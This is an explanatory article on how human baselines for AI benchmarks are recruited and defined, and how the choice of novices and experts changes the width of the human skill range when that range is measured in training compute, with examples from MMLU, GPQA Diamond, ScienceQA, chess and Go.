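# Who counts as novice and expert in the human baselines of AI benchmarks

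## Human baselines, training compute and the distance between two human scores

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI models. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions on dozens of school, university and professional subjects. OSWorld consists of tasks on a computer desktop. Many benchmarks come with a human baseline, which is the score people got on the same material or an estimate of what they would get. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026), which collects these baselines, lists 72.4% for OSWorld, the score of computer science students who did not know the software. A model that gets 72% on OSWorld is therefore about as good at these tasks as those students were.

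Some benchmarks have two human baselines, a low one from people who know little about the subject and a high one from people who know a lot. Some analysts mark both scores on a chart of model accuracy against training compute. They use how much more compute a model needed to reach the high score than the low one as a measure of the range of human skill. The result depends on who took the test and under what conditions, and choosing different people can easily change it by a factor of a hundred.

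### Where the human scores come from

Most human scores come from five sources. Crowdworkers do small paid tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, and they produced the lower of MMLU's two human scores. Students are easy for university laboratories to recruit, and they range from undergraduates with no background in the subject to teenagers training for mathematics competitions. Out-of-domain PhDs hold or are pursuing a doctorate in a field other than the one tested, like a chemist who attempts the physics questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard four-option science questions. In-domain specialists have advanced training or professional work in the tested field, and they produced GPQA Diamond's higher human score. Exam percentiles require no recruits, because if the questions come from a real exam, researchers can look up what a candidate at the 95th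 percentile, for example, scored. MMLU's higher human score was estimated this way. A few benchmarks also report the score of a top performer, someone chosen for exceptional results, such as an Olympiad medallist.

Anyone with access to a model can rerun it under the same settings, but human scores are much less uniform because they come from separate studies. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab points out that one study may have thousands of crowdworkers and another a handful of experts, with different incentives, time limits and access to tools. The Lab sorts people into groups, most of which have only two to four scores each.

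*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for the chemical and biological tests in AI developers' model reports, therefore asks for details that many baselines lack. Developers who cite a human baseline should report how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they had during the test. If the human figure is neither an average nor the same statistic as the model's, developers should also justify the choice, because the best score among twenty people can be much higher than their average.

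### Training compute and orders of magnitude

Developers train a model by running an enormous number of examples through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* describes as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The biggest training runs likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026.

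Ratios are easier to handle than differences for numbers this large. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP is two OOMs, or a factor of 100. A tripling is about half an OOM, and a doubling is about 0.3. Because OOMs are exponents, multiplying two factors adds their OOMs.

Developers often keep their compute figures to themselves, so somebody has to estimate them. Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a large public database of AI models, describes its two main methods in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. One starts from the hardware: the number of chips, multiplied by the time they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they really achieved, which is typically 30 to 50% in large runs. The other counts operations from the model's design. For the language models in common use it comes down to a short rule:

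training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

The examples here are tokens, which are words and word fragments. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, using each once. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

For many other models, the inputs to the compute estimates are partly guesswork. Epoch AI grades its estimates by their 90% confidence intervals, which fall within a factor of 3 of the estimate for the best grade, a factor of 10 for the middle grade, and a factor of 31 (1.5 orders of magnitude) for the "speculative" grade. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is graded speculative because it relies on secondhand reports of the training time and hardware.

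Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses to answer questions. Reasoning at length before replying can therefore raise a model's accuracy without adding to its training compute.

### Accuracy against the logarithm of compute

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) plots each model's accuracy against its training compute on two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of a set of competition mathematics problems. In the data that Epoch AI published with the GPQA Diamond chart, Meta's Llama 2-70B took 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and scored 25%, the score expected from random guessing among four options. Llama 3-70B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 38%, and Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scored 51%.

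On a linear axis that ends at the third model, the first model would sit 2% of the way along and the second 21%, and anything smaller would be too close to the left edge to see. A logarithmic axis gives every tenfold increase (one OOM) the same length. On that axis, the first and second models are about 1 OOM apart and the second and third about 0.7 OOMs apart, and the slope of the chart can conveniently be measured in percentage points gained per OOM.

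The relation is straight only in the middle. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a statistical study of 179 models and 38 benchmarks, describe it with two equations. The first gives the score of a model on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C stands for the model's capability, D for the benchmark's difficulty, and α for how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half where C equals D. The second equation makes capability grow in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F, as long as the training method stays the same:

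C = k log F + b

Here k is the capability gained per unit of log compute, and b reflects the quality of the method. Substituting the second equation into the first gives an S-curve of accuracy against log compute. At the bottom of the curve, models are too weak for the test and score around zero, or around 25% on a four-option test. At the top, they can gain little more, and faulty questions may keep them below 100%. Another order of magnitude of compute adds a roughly constant number of points only in the middle of the curve.

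Ho and colleagues acknowledge that measuring capability with one number is a simplification. Claude models scored higher than the equations predict on a coding benchmark and lower on a visual one. This matters less for a single benchmark than for a general index, but scores will still scatter around any curve, however accurate the compute figures are.

### Effective compute

Much of the scatter comes simply from improvements in training methods. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data. DeepSeek-V2, released eleven months later, scored 42% with 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth as much. Even if GPT-4's true figure is at the low end of Epoch AI's range, DeepSeek-V2 used only an eighth as much compute.

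Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It measures how much compute an older method would have needed for the same result. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson expresses it as software quality times physical compute, so one FLOP with 2025 software might achieve as much as ten with 2020 software. If a new model uses four times the training compute of last year's and a method three times as efficient, its training compute has grown by 0.6 orders of magnitude, but its effective compute has grown twelvefold, or about 1.1 orders of magnitude.

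How fast methods improve is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that the compute needed for a fixed result halves every six to eight months. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is faster, a sixfold fall each year, but results from the model families they used to calibrate it ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that some of the most important algorithmic improvements help large models far more than small ones, so the measured gain depends on the model's size and the older method used for comparison. An effective-compute figure therefore means little unless its author names the older method. Plain training compute avoids this problem, but it doesn't include the gains from better methods.

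### The novice line, the expert line and the width

The chart shows the human scores as two horizontal lines. The novice line is the human score that an analyst takes as the bottom of the skill range on a benchmark, and the expert line is the score taken as the top. Each line crosses the models' curve at a certain amount of training compute, and the width is the number of OOMs between the two amounts. If the curve reaches the novice line at 10²² FLOP and the expert line at 10²⁶, the width is four OOMs, so a model at the expert line took 10,000 times as much compute to train as one at the novice line.

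Where the curve is close to straight, there is no need to find the two crossing points. The slope is enough:

width = (expert score − novice score) / (percentage points gained per tenfold increase in compute)

On a hypothetical benchmark, novices score 50%, experts score 90%, and models gain 10 points per order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute. The 40-point gap between novices and experts therefore spans four OOMs. The assumed slope is close to the one Denain found on GPQA Diamond, about 12 points per OOM.

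Suppose the same laboratory recruits science graduates as its novices instead of crowdworkers who hurry through the questions for a small fee. The novice line rises by 20 points to 70%, while the experts, questions and models stay the same. The gap is now 20 points, and the width falls from four OOMs to two, or from a factor of 10,000 in compute to a factor of 100. If the novice line had fallen by 20 points to 30%, the width would have been six OOMs, a factor of a million.

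A shift in either human score changes the width by the size of the shift divided by the slope, so recruitment distorts the width most on benchmarks where models improve slowly with compute. The move from 50% to 70% would have reduced the width by only one OOM at 20 points per OOM, but by four at 5 points per OOM. Many real human baselines could shift by 20 points if researchers recruited different people or paid them differently.

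The formula also works only if both lines lie on the steep part of the S-curve. Near the top, each further point takes more compute than the slope in the middle suggests, so the formula underestimates the distance between the novice line and an expert line at 97%. A novice line at chance level is a worse problem, because every model below a certain size scores about 25% on a four-option test. No particular amount of compute corresponds to that score, so the width has no definite lower end.

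### What the width is for

A gap of 40 percentage points between novices and experts may be easy or very hard for a machine to cross, and the size of the gap doesn't show which. *The range of human intelligence*, a web page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, proposed comparing levels of performance by how difficult it is to build a machine that reaches them. Training compute is a measurable proxy for part of that difficulty.

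The width matters because it indicates how quickly AI passes from mediocre to outstanding human performance in a field. If it is small, a model that matches a mediocre chemist needs only a modest increase in scale to match the best, and people who planned around the weaker model get little warning. If it is large, there is a long period in which AI is useful but clearly worse than good professionals. People have argued for years over whether the human range is narrow in this sense. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, observed that chess programs took about four decades to go from beginner level to beating Garry Kasparov, then the world champion.

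Some forecasters also want to convert in the other direction, from compute to human skill. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute is worth slightly more than one standard deviation of ability within a profession. One standard deviation is the distance from the median practitioner to about the 84th percentile. The essay gives the figure "huge error bars" and bases it partly on a comparison of the exam percentiles of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

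The distance between two human scores, measured in training compute, is a ratio. To convert it to years, divide its size in orders of magnitude (OOMs) by the number of OOMs that compute grows each year. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy does this for a different gap, between AI that can perform a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that can perform all of them. Four OOMs of effective compute take eight years at half an OOM a year, and would take four years at one OOM a year.

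## Deciding which people mark the bottom and the top

Before anyone recruits participants, an analyst has to decide which human range the two lines should mark. People use "human range" to mean at least four different things.

| Range | Bottom | Top | What mostly separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained to trained | Someone new to the task | Someone with years of practice | Learning |
| Median adult to best adult | The middle of the whole adult population | The best scorer in that population | Learning, interest and ability |
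| Ordinary to best practitioner | A typical member of a profession | The best member of it | Ability, experience and specialisation |
| Equal training | A typical learner after a fixed course of study | The best learner after the same course | Capacity to learn |

The median adult can also be an untrained one. Most adults have never studied organic chemistry, so the median adult is untrained for an organic chemistry test. But the median adult has had decades of practice at reading, so an untrained baseline for a reading test would consist of people who cannot read.

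Human baselines rarely fit neatly into one row. On GPQA Diamond, out-of-domain PhDs scored 21.9% and in-domain specialists scored 81.2%. Most of that gap presumably comes from training in a particular science, so it doesn't show how far the best chemist is ahead of an ordinary one. Estimating how long AI will be useful to chemists before it outperforms all of them requires knowing the range from ordinary to best practitioner. Redwood Research's guess about standard deviations within a profession also concerns that range.

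Evidence on practitioners is thin and mostly about output. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. Programmers are said to vary by a similar factor, but this is debated. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and at least one scored 100. All these people were good enough to be in the field, so the range across all adults must be wider.

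### Chess, Go and image classification

Chess has the best records. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, calculated from game results. A beginner has a rating of about 800, and the highest any human had reached was Magnus Carlsen's 2882. A program played at about 800 in 1957, according to a chart that gives no sources, and the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 in 2006, so the crossing took about 49 years. Grace's earlier account counts four decades, ending with Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't establish that the machine was the stronger player overall.

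Those 49 years cover the range from untrained to trained. The same page gives a rating of 1500 for an average player and 2200 for professional level. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the leading program on a Swedish rating list had a rating of 1631 in 1984, and a program had passed human level by 2005. Programs thus took a little over two decades to go from average player to champion, or somewhat longer if an earlier program had already reached 1500.

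The same choice can be expressed in hardware. Grace reports that chess programs gain 30 to 60 Elo points each time the hardware doubles. If that rate held across the whole scale, the three starting points would give these ranges:

| Range in chess | Ratings | Gap in points | OOMs of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner to record holder | 800 to 2882 | 2,082 | 10 to 21 |
| Average player to record holder | 1500 to 2882 | 1,382 | 7 to 14 |
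| Professional to record holder | 2200 to 2882 | 682 | 3 to 7 |

These figures are for the hardware that runs an unchanged program, so they don't give the width of the range in training compute. Still, with the same game, programs and champion, starting from a professional instead of a beginner makes the range a third as wide.

Programs took over thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman level in Go, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). They were better than beginners by 1987, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in 2017. The starting date relies on informed guesses, because early programs tended not to play in human tournaments and so had no ratings. AI Impacts (2020) also lists over thirty years for English draughts and about twenty for the video game StarCraft. The StarCraft figure stops at "high professional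 level", which is lower than the top level used for the board games.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers image classification, where the participant sees a photograph and may name five categories it could belong to. Five untrained people, including friends of the researchers, scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. The better of two trained annotators had an error rate of 5.1%, so the expert line is 94.9%. The neural network AlexNet passed the untrained median in 2012 with 84.7%, and ResNet passed the trained annotator three years later with 95.5%.

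Setting the novice line at the weakest of the five people, rather than the median, would widen the gap to the trained annotator from 14 percentage points to 21. Setting it at the best of the five would narrow the gap to 6 points, and AlexNet would not yet have reached the line in 2012.

The difference between three years in vision and 49 in chess also doesn't show that the human range is sixteen times narrower in vision, because the people marking the top were selected and trained so differently. Carlsen is the best of many millions of chess players and has practised since childhood, while the ImageNet annotator was the better of two people and had practised on a few hundred images. AI Impacts points out that classifying these pictures is not a popular activity, so nobody knows what a highly talented and well-trained person would score.

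For the American quiz show Jeopardy, the lowest human level in the comparison is already that of a champion. AI Impacts estimates that AI took two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion to beating Ken Jennings, one of the show's greatest players, in 2011. The gap between a beginner and a weaker champion is unknown. AI Impacts would be surprised if the full range, starting from a beginner, took less than four times as long, so it suggests at least a decade.

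### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known argument for a narrow range of human intelligence is *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He says people usually picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He draws a longer line, with a mouse and a chimpanzee on the left, the village idiot and Einstein almost next to each other a little further on, and a lot of empty space to the right. He places the two men close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein's advantage may come down to a few "engine tweaks". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

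The distance in the drawing is between brain designs, and the essay contains no estimate of the time or compute AI would need to cover it. But many readers concluded that AI would move from the lower level to the higher one very quickly. Yudkowsky later agreed that he had underestimated how long this would take. He added that this period was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village-idiot level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024.

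AI Impacts argues that the range of human ability is wide, mainly because AI systems took a long time to cross it in games. It also argues that similar brains need not perform similarly. Runners' bodies have nearly identical designs too, yet the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners. Harmful mutations enter the human genome in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so some people will always think less well than others. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design, or that adding a random part would improve it.

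This argument weakens the case for a narrow range but doesn't prove that the range is wide. AI Impacts accepts this, noting that people would vary under almost any theory of intelligence, so their variation reveals little about how fast AI will improve. The remaining evidence comes from games, and AI Impacts concedes that most of its examples are board games, which may be unusual.

Grace suggests why general AI might cross the range faster than chess programs did. The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10% of the average, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. Brain size has a correlation of roughly one third with intelligence, so seven standard deviations of size correspond to about two of intelligence, which by one estimate corresponds to 300 Elo points in chess. At 300 points per doubling, going from beginner to record holder would take seven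 doublings, or about two orders of magnitude, compared with 10 to 21 for chess programs. Grace calls each of the correlations problematic, and the calculation extends differences between ordinary brains to sizes that no human has. It still shows how much the apparent range depends on the kind of system that crosses it.

Another reply is that both sides mix up ability and practice. Carlsen would beat nearly anyone at chess, but he played for hours a day as a child, and most people have hardly played at all. His rating rose from about 2000 in his youth to 2882 in 2014, so practice and growing up raised it by nearly 900 points, more than the gap between a professional's rating and the record. On this view, much of the observed range would vanish if everyone had the same training.

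Go allows a rough calculation of how much the choice of people matters. Suppose that the median person could reach a few amateur dan, the level of a strong club player, after extensive practice. About ten handicap stones might then separate an unusually weak learner from the best player in the world. If each doubling of a program's size adds about one stone of strength, a guess that applies to programs about as strong as DeepMind's AlphaZero, ten stones require a model 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times larger, which is three orders of magnitude. About 36 ranks separate a complete beginner from a top amateur. At one stone per rank and the same rate of doubling, that range would require about eleven orders of magnitude.

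This reply's weak point is its assumption that people learn at similar rates. Some people struggle with reading or simple sums after years of teaching, and equal lessons would not bring them level with the rest. László Polgár trained his three daughters in chess from early childhood, and all three became very strong players, though none matched Kasparov. The case doesn't settle the question, because sisters share too much besides their training. Few people have had equal training in any demanding skill, so the size of the equal-training range is largely a matter of judgement.

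Training compute doesn't separate capacity from study. It grows with the number of parameters, which is something like the size of a brain, and with the amount of training text, which is something like the amount of study. The gap between novice and expert, measured in training compute, can therefore be large even if people differ little in capacity. Yudkowsky's claim is about the range of brain designs and AI Impacts' evidence is about the range of skill at games, so both could be right.

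### Sorting the participants into tiers

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to put several kinds of people on one scale. In March 2026 it sorted published human scores into tiers and entered each tier into Ho and colleagues' equations as if it were an AI model, which gave each tier a capability score, C.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Capability | Human scores behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowdworkers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4%, TriviaQA 79.7% |
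| Skilled generalist | People with advanced education in another field | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4% |
| Domain expert | PhD-level specialists and expert professionals | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of domain experts | Experts whose answers count together | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top performer | Elite performers, the top 5% of test takers, or the best result | 4.53 | MATH 90%, GeoBench 90% |

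Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a capability of 2.54 on this scale, the same as the domain experts, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had 2.81.

The width of the human range depends heavily on which tiers mark its ends. The distance from skilled generalist to domain expert is 1.00 unit, from average human to domain expert 1.99, and from average human to top performer 3.98. Because Ho and colleagues' capability scale is linear in log compute, the widths in orders of magnitude of compute keep the same proportions, about one to two to four, however much compute a unit represents. If the narrowest range were two orders of magnitude, the widest would be about eight. The time between tiers also depends on the choice of top tier. The best models passed the average human in December 2022 and the domain expert 29 months later, in May 2025. The Lab projected that they would pass the top performer in October 2027, 58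 months after they passed the average human.

These figures are based on very few scores, and several are odd. The Lab includes TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, among the average human's scores but also lists it among the benchmarks it removed from the analysis, so the average human's figure may be based on only two scores. The 79.6% for PRBench Finance, a set of professional finance tasks, is the rate at which experts agreed with one another, not the share of tasks they got right. The Lab enters the two MATH scores under Level 5, although according to its own table they come from problems of all levels. Level 5 alone would probably have been harder for both people.

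The top performer's position is especially fragile. It depends on one mathematician and one player of GeoBench, which tests how well someone can tell where a photograph was taken. Both scored 90%, where the S-curve is already flattening. Solving Ho and colleagues' first equation for capability gives

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

where s is the score as a fraction. On a benchmark with α = 1, a rise from 50% to 55% adds 0.2 to the capability, but a rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. That is three quarters of the distance between a skilled generalist and a domain expert, from five percentage points on one test.

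### Scores that changed tier

In September 2026 the Lab published a revised scheme with nine tiers, including two for high-school students. Two of the most important scores stayed the same but moved to different tiers. MMLU's 89.8%, an estimate from exam percentiles, moved from domain expert to high-school top performer. MATH's 90%, scored by a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, moved from top performer to domain expert.

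Each label is defensible. The 89.8% would also have fitted a third tier, top performer, since the March definition of that tier includes the top 5% of test takers and the estimate uses the 95th percentile. The medallist counts as a top performer because he was exceptional at contest problems, but he was also a university student with advanced training in the field, which makes him something like a domain expert.

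The move affects anyone who takes the novice and expert lines from the labels. In March, MMLU had an average-human score of 34.5% and a domain-expert score of 89.8%, a gap of 55 points. In September it had no domain-expert score, and the same 55 points separated crowdworkers from strong students. MATH gained a domain-expert score, so its 50-point gap, which ran from skilled generalist to top performer in March, ran from skilled generalist to domain expert in September. An analyst who averaged the generalist-to-expert gap over all benchmarks would have left MATH out in March and included it in September.

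The top tier also lost its only mathematician, which left nobody in it whom the Lab had chosen for achievement in science or mathematics. In September the tier consisted of the GeoBench player and the best human rater on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. That rater scored 94.4%, while the average rater scored 67.7%.

### When average people outrank experts

When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab ran its March analysis on all benchmarks at once, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert.

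The groups had taken different tests. Crowdworkers and volunteers had mostly answered common-sense questions or solved visual puzzles, which are easy for people but were long difficult for AI models. Specialists had mostly answered questions like those in GPQA Diamond. The equations estimate a benchmark's difficulty almost entirely from AI models' scores on it, so a high score on a test that models do badly on produces a high capability estimate, even if almost any adult could get that score.

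The formula can rank crowdworkers above physicists, as a made-up case shows. Two benchmarks are equally hard for AI, with D = 2 and α = 1. Crowdworkers score 90% on one that tests common sense, and physicists score 75% on one that tests graduate physics. The formula gives the crowdworkers 2 + 2.2 = 4.2 and the physicists 2 + 1.1 = 3.1. Neither group has taken the other's benchmark, so nothing in the data corrects the result.

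For its main results, the Lab dropped the eight of 38 benchmarks that were designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. The capability scores of 0.55 to 4.53 come from the remaining 30. In a separate test, it kept all 38 and filled in some of the missing scores by hand, giving skilled generalists and experts 100% wherever average humans had scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then ranked above the average human, whose capability score was still too high. The Lab suspects that the remaining error comes from missing average-human scores on hard benchmarks.

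Tasks often have an expert line but no novice line. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, which compares people and programs in five areas including poker and image classification, found tasks on which researchers had tested programs only against experts.

The September scheme deals with the problem in two ways. It replaces the single capability score with four scores, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks that a model carries out by itself, and older question-answering benchmarks. It also sets an order for the human tiers in advance. A domain expert must be at least as good as a skilled generalist on all four skills, and a committee must be at least as good as one of its members. The scheme sets no order where none is obvious, as between a top performer and a committee of experts.

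The imposed order rules out the absurd ranking, but it also means that the ranking is no longer a finding. "At least as good" is true whether the expert is barely ahead or far ahead, so the size of each gap has to come from the scores and the model's other assumptions. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score.

The Lab fitted the model ten times and got two different solutions. Six runs placed the human tiers in one position and four in another, with the largest difference on the long tasks, and both solutions matched the scores equally well. AI models had probably passed the average human on abstract puzzles in the majority solution, but not in the minority one. The projected dates for passing the various tiers differed by months to years.

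In both versions, the best models scored above every human tier on scientific knowledge and reasoning. Six months earlier, the March projection had put models more than a year from reaching the top performer. Models had improved since then, but the Lab had also changed the tiers, the benchmarks and the number of skills, so progress alone doesn't explain the difference.

More scores from the same people on the same tests would settle much of this. In the September table, only MATH and several versions of GPQA have scores from both skilled generalists and domain experts. No benchmark has scores from both average humans and domain experts. In March, only MMLU had both, but that ended when its 89.8% score moved to the high-school tier.

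## Recruiting novices: crowdworkers, students and PhDs from other fields

A novice is someone who doesn't know the subject. On most benchmarks that describes nearly everyone, and researchers have recruited novices as different as crowdworkers, students and people with a doctorate in another science. The table lists six groups whose scores an analyst could use as a novice baseline.

| Benchmark | Who answered | Screening | Score | Chance level |
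|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Mechanical Turk workers | None mentioned | 34.5% | 25% |
| MMLU, 100 questions | Four people hired through a data-labelling company | By the company; the researchers then left out a fifth person, who scored 84% | 57.2% | 25% |
| ScienceQA | Mechanical Turk workers | High-school degree, and at least four of five trial questions right | 88.4% | 39.8% |
| OSWorld | Computer science students | Unfamiliar with the software | 72.4% | About 0% |
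| GPQA Diamond | Out-of-domain PhDs | Doctorate held or in progress | 21.9% | 25% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Ten people, mostly from the arts and social sciences | Self-reported background | 5.1% | 0.1% to 6% |

Most of these scores come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the groups. Only the two MMLU scores come from the same test. They differ by 23 percentage points, although both come from people without special training.

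### Two groups of non-specialists on MMLU

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that "unspecialized humans" from Amazon Mechanical Turk got 34.5% right on its benchmark, MMLU. The benchmark has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected them from free online sources, including practice questions for the American medical licensing exam. The paper's main text has only one sentence about the Mechanical Turk workers, and doesn't say how many there were, how many questions each answered, or whether anyone checked that they were trying.

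That score is less than ten points above chance. If test-takers either know an answer or guess among the four options, one who knows a share k of the answers scores k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 34.5% therefore means knowing about 13% of the answers, which is surprisingly little for a test that includes elementary mathematics and American history.

Two years later, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) got much better results from non-specialists in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, which studies how people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. They hired five people through Surge AI, a company that supplies workers to label data. Each person answered 100 randomly chosen MMLU questions without web search, an AI model or any other help. Four of them averaged 57.2%. The researchers excluded the fifth, who scored 84%, from the results. If these people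 also either knew an answer or guessed at random, the four knew about 43% of the answers and the fifth about 79%.

The hired participants had several advantages over the crowdworkers. Surge AI selected and trained them and paid them by the hour. They got no bonus for correct answers, but the researchers thought all of them made a serious effort, and each sent several pages of questions and comments. They had also practised before the unaided round by answering 100 other MMLU questions with an AI assistant, seeing the correct answer after each one. The researchers doubt this taught them much, because the subjects are so varied. Accuracy in the assisted round hardly rose from the first half to the second.

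The questions had also improved. Pilot runs for the 2022 study revealed recurring formatting errors in MMLU, and the benchmark's maintainers fixed the most systematic ones before the participants started. Some of the crowdworkers' mistakes may have come from faulty questions.

Bowman and colleagues believed that nobody had asked people to answer MMLU questions before. They seem to have missed the crowdworker score, which was already two years old, so their paper doesn't try to explain why the two scores differ. Carelessness alone could explain the crowdworkers' 34.5% average only if about 70% of all their answers were random clicks, assuming that those who tried were as good as the four hired participants. A mixture of careless answers, weaker knowledge and bad questions seems more likely.

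MMLU's higher human score is 89.8%, so the gap is 55 points if the crowdworkers are the novices and 33 points if the four participants hired from Surge AI are. This choice also changes when AI passed the novice score. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. The three smaller ones scored around 25%. The largest scored 43.9%, so in 2020 it was already ahead of the crowdworkers but still 13 points behind the Surge AI participants.

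### The participant who knew too much

Leaving out the best scorer made sense for the 2022 experiment because its design, called sandwiching, requires a task on which an AI model does better than the participants but worse than specialists. The participants try to get reliable answers out of the model, and the researchers check whether they succeeded using the specialists' answers or an answer key. This setup simulates a future in which nobody can check the AI's work directly.

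The design fails if a participant doesn't need the model. The model scored at most 66% on MMLU by itself, so the person who scored 84% had little to gain from its help. Bowman and colleagues dropped the best participant on their second task, a reading test with a strict time limit, for the same reason. That person scored 89%, while the other four averaged 49%. They couldn't entirely rule out cheating, but they concluded from their other dealings with the two people that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. They call the removal "a real but unavoidable selection effect".

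A human baseline has a different purpose: it should show how people of a certain kind score. The fifth participant came from the same company by the same route as the other four, and including them raises the average from 57.2% to 62.6%. Removing people because they did well necessarily lowers the novice baseline, especially in groups whose members' scores vary widely.

The exclusion also makes the definition of a novice depend on the AI. The fifth participant was unsuitable because the 2022 model was weaker than they were. Next to a model that scored 95%, the same person would have counted as a non-expert. A novice baseline defined this way would rise as models improved, even if the people tested knew no more than before.

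Researchers can fairly exclude people from a baseline if the reason doesn't depend on their scores. They should exclude someone who looked up the answers in a closed-book test, for example, or a nurse in the novice group for a medical exam. But they have to set these rules before they see the results.

### Screening questions

Crowdworker studies more often have the opposite problem, because researchers remove the people who do badly. *Learn to Explain* (Lu, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) introduced ScienceQA, a set of 21,208 multiple-choice questions from American school curricula, many of them with pictures. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers to answer the 4,241 test questions in batches of ten, with five extra training questions mixed into each batch as an entrance exam. They counted only workers who had at least a high-school degree and got four or more of the five right. These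 workers scored 88.4% on the test questions. The paper's account of the procedure doesn't give the number who failed the exam.

Researchers need a way to screen workers on a platform where people earn the same for clicking at random. However, if the screening exam uses the benchmark's own questions, it excludes both careless workers and those who try hard but don't know the answers, and the novice baseline is meant to represent the second group.

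A small calculation shows the size of the effect. A worker who gets a share p of such questions right passes the exam with probability

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

In a hypothetical crowd, one third guesses and gets 40% right, about the chance level on ScienceQA, where many questions have only two options. Another third gets 60% right, and the last third gets 90%.

| Accuracy | Probability of passing |
|---|---|
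| 40% | 9% |
| 60% | 34% |
| 90% | 92% |

The whole crowd averages 63%, while those who pass the exam average 79%, because most of them come from the best third. The exam therefore raises the novice baseline by 16 points. Removing only the guessers would have raised it by 12 points, to 75%. The other four points come from removing people who were trying.

The same exam would have reversed the Surge AI result. If five MMLU questions had been the screen, the participant who scored 84% would have passed about 82% of the time, and each of the other four about 29% of the time. Over many such groups, the people who passed would average about 68%. The same five people therefore produce a novice baseline of 57%, 63% or 68%, depending on the exclusion rule.

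Researchers can avoid most of this by testing workers' attention rather than their knowledge. A question such as "choose the second option" catches people who click at random without removing those who don't know the subject. Publishing the average score both with and without the workers who failed would also help, because an attentive but unselected crowd would probably score between the two.

Another, simpler reason for the workers' high score on ScienceQA is that they had been to school. Most of the questions come from grades 3 to 8, for children of roughly 8 to 14. The workers got 91.6% on the questions for grades 1 to 6 and 82.4% on those for grades 7 to 12. They were untrained only in that nobody had prepared them for this test. Experts could beat the workers' overall score by at most 12 points, so ScienceQA can't show a wide gap between novices and experts.

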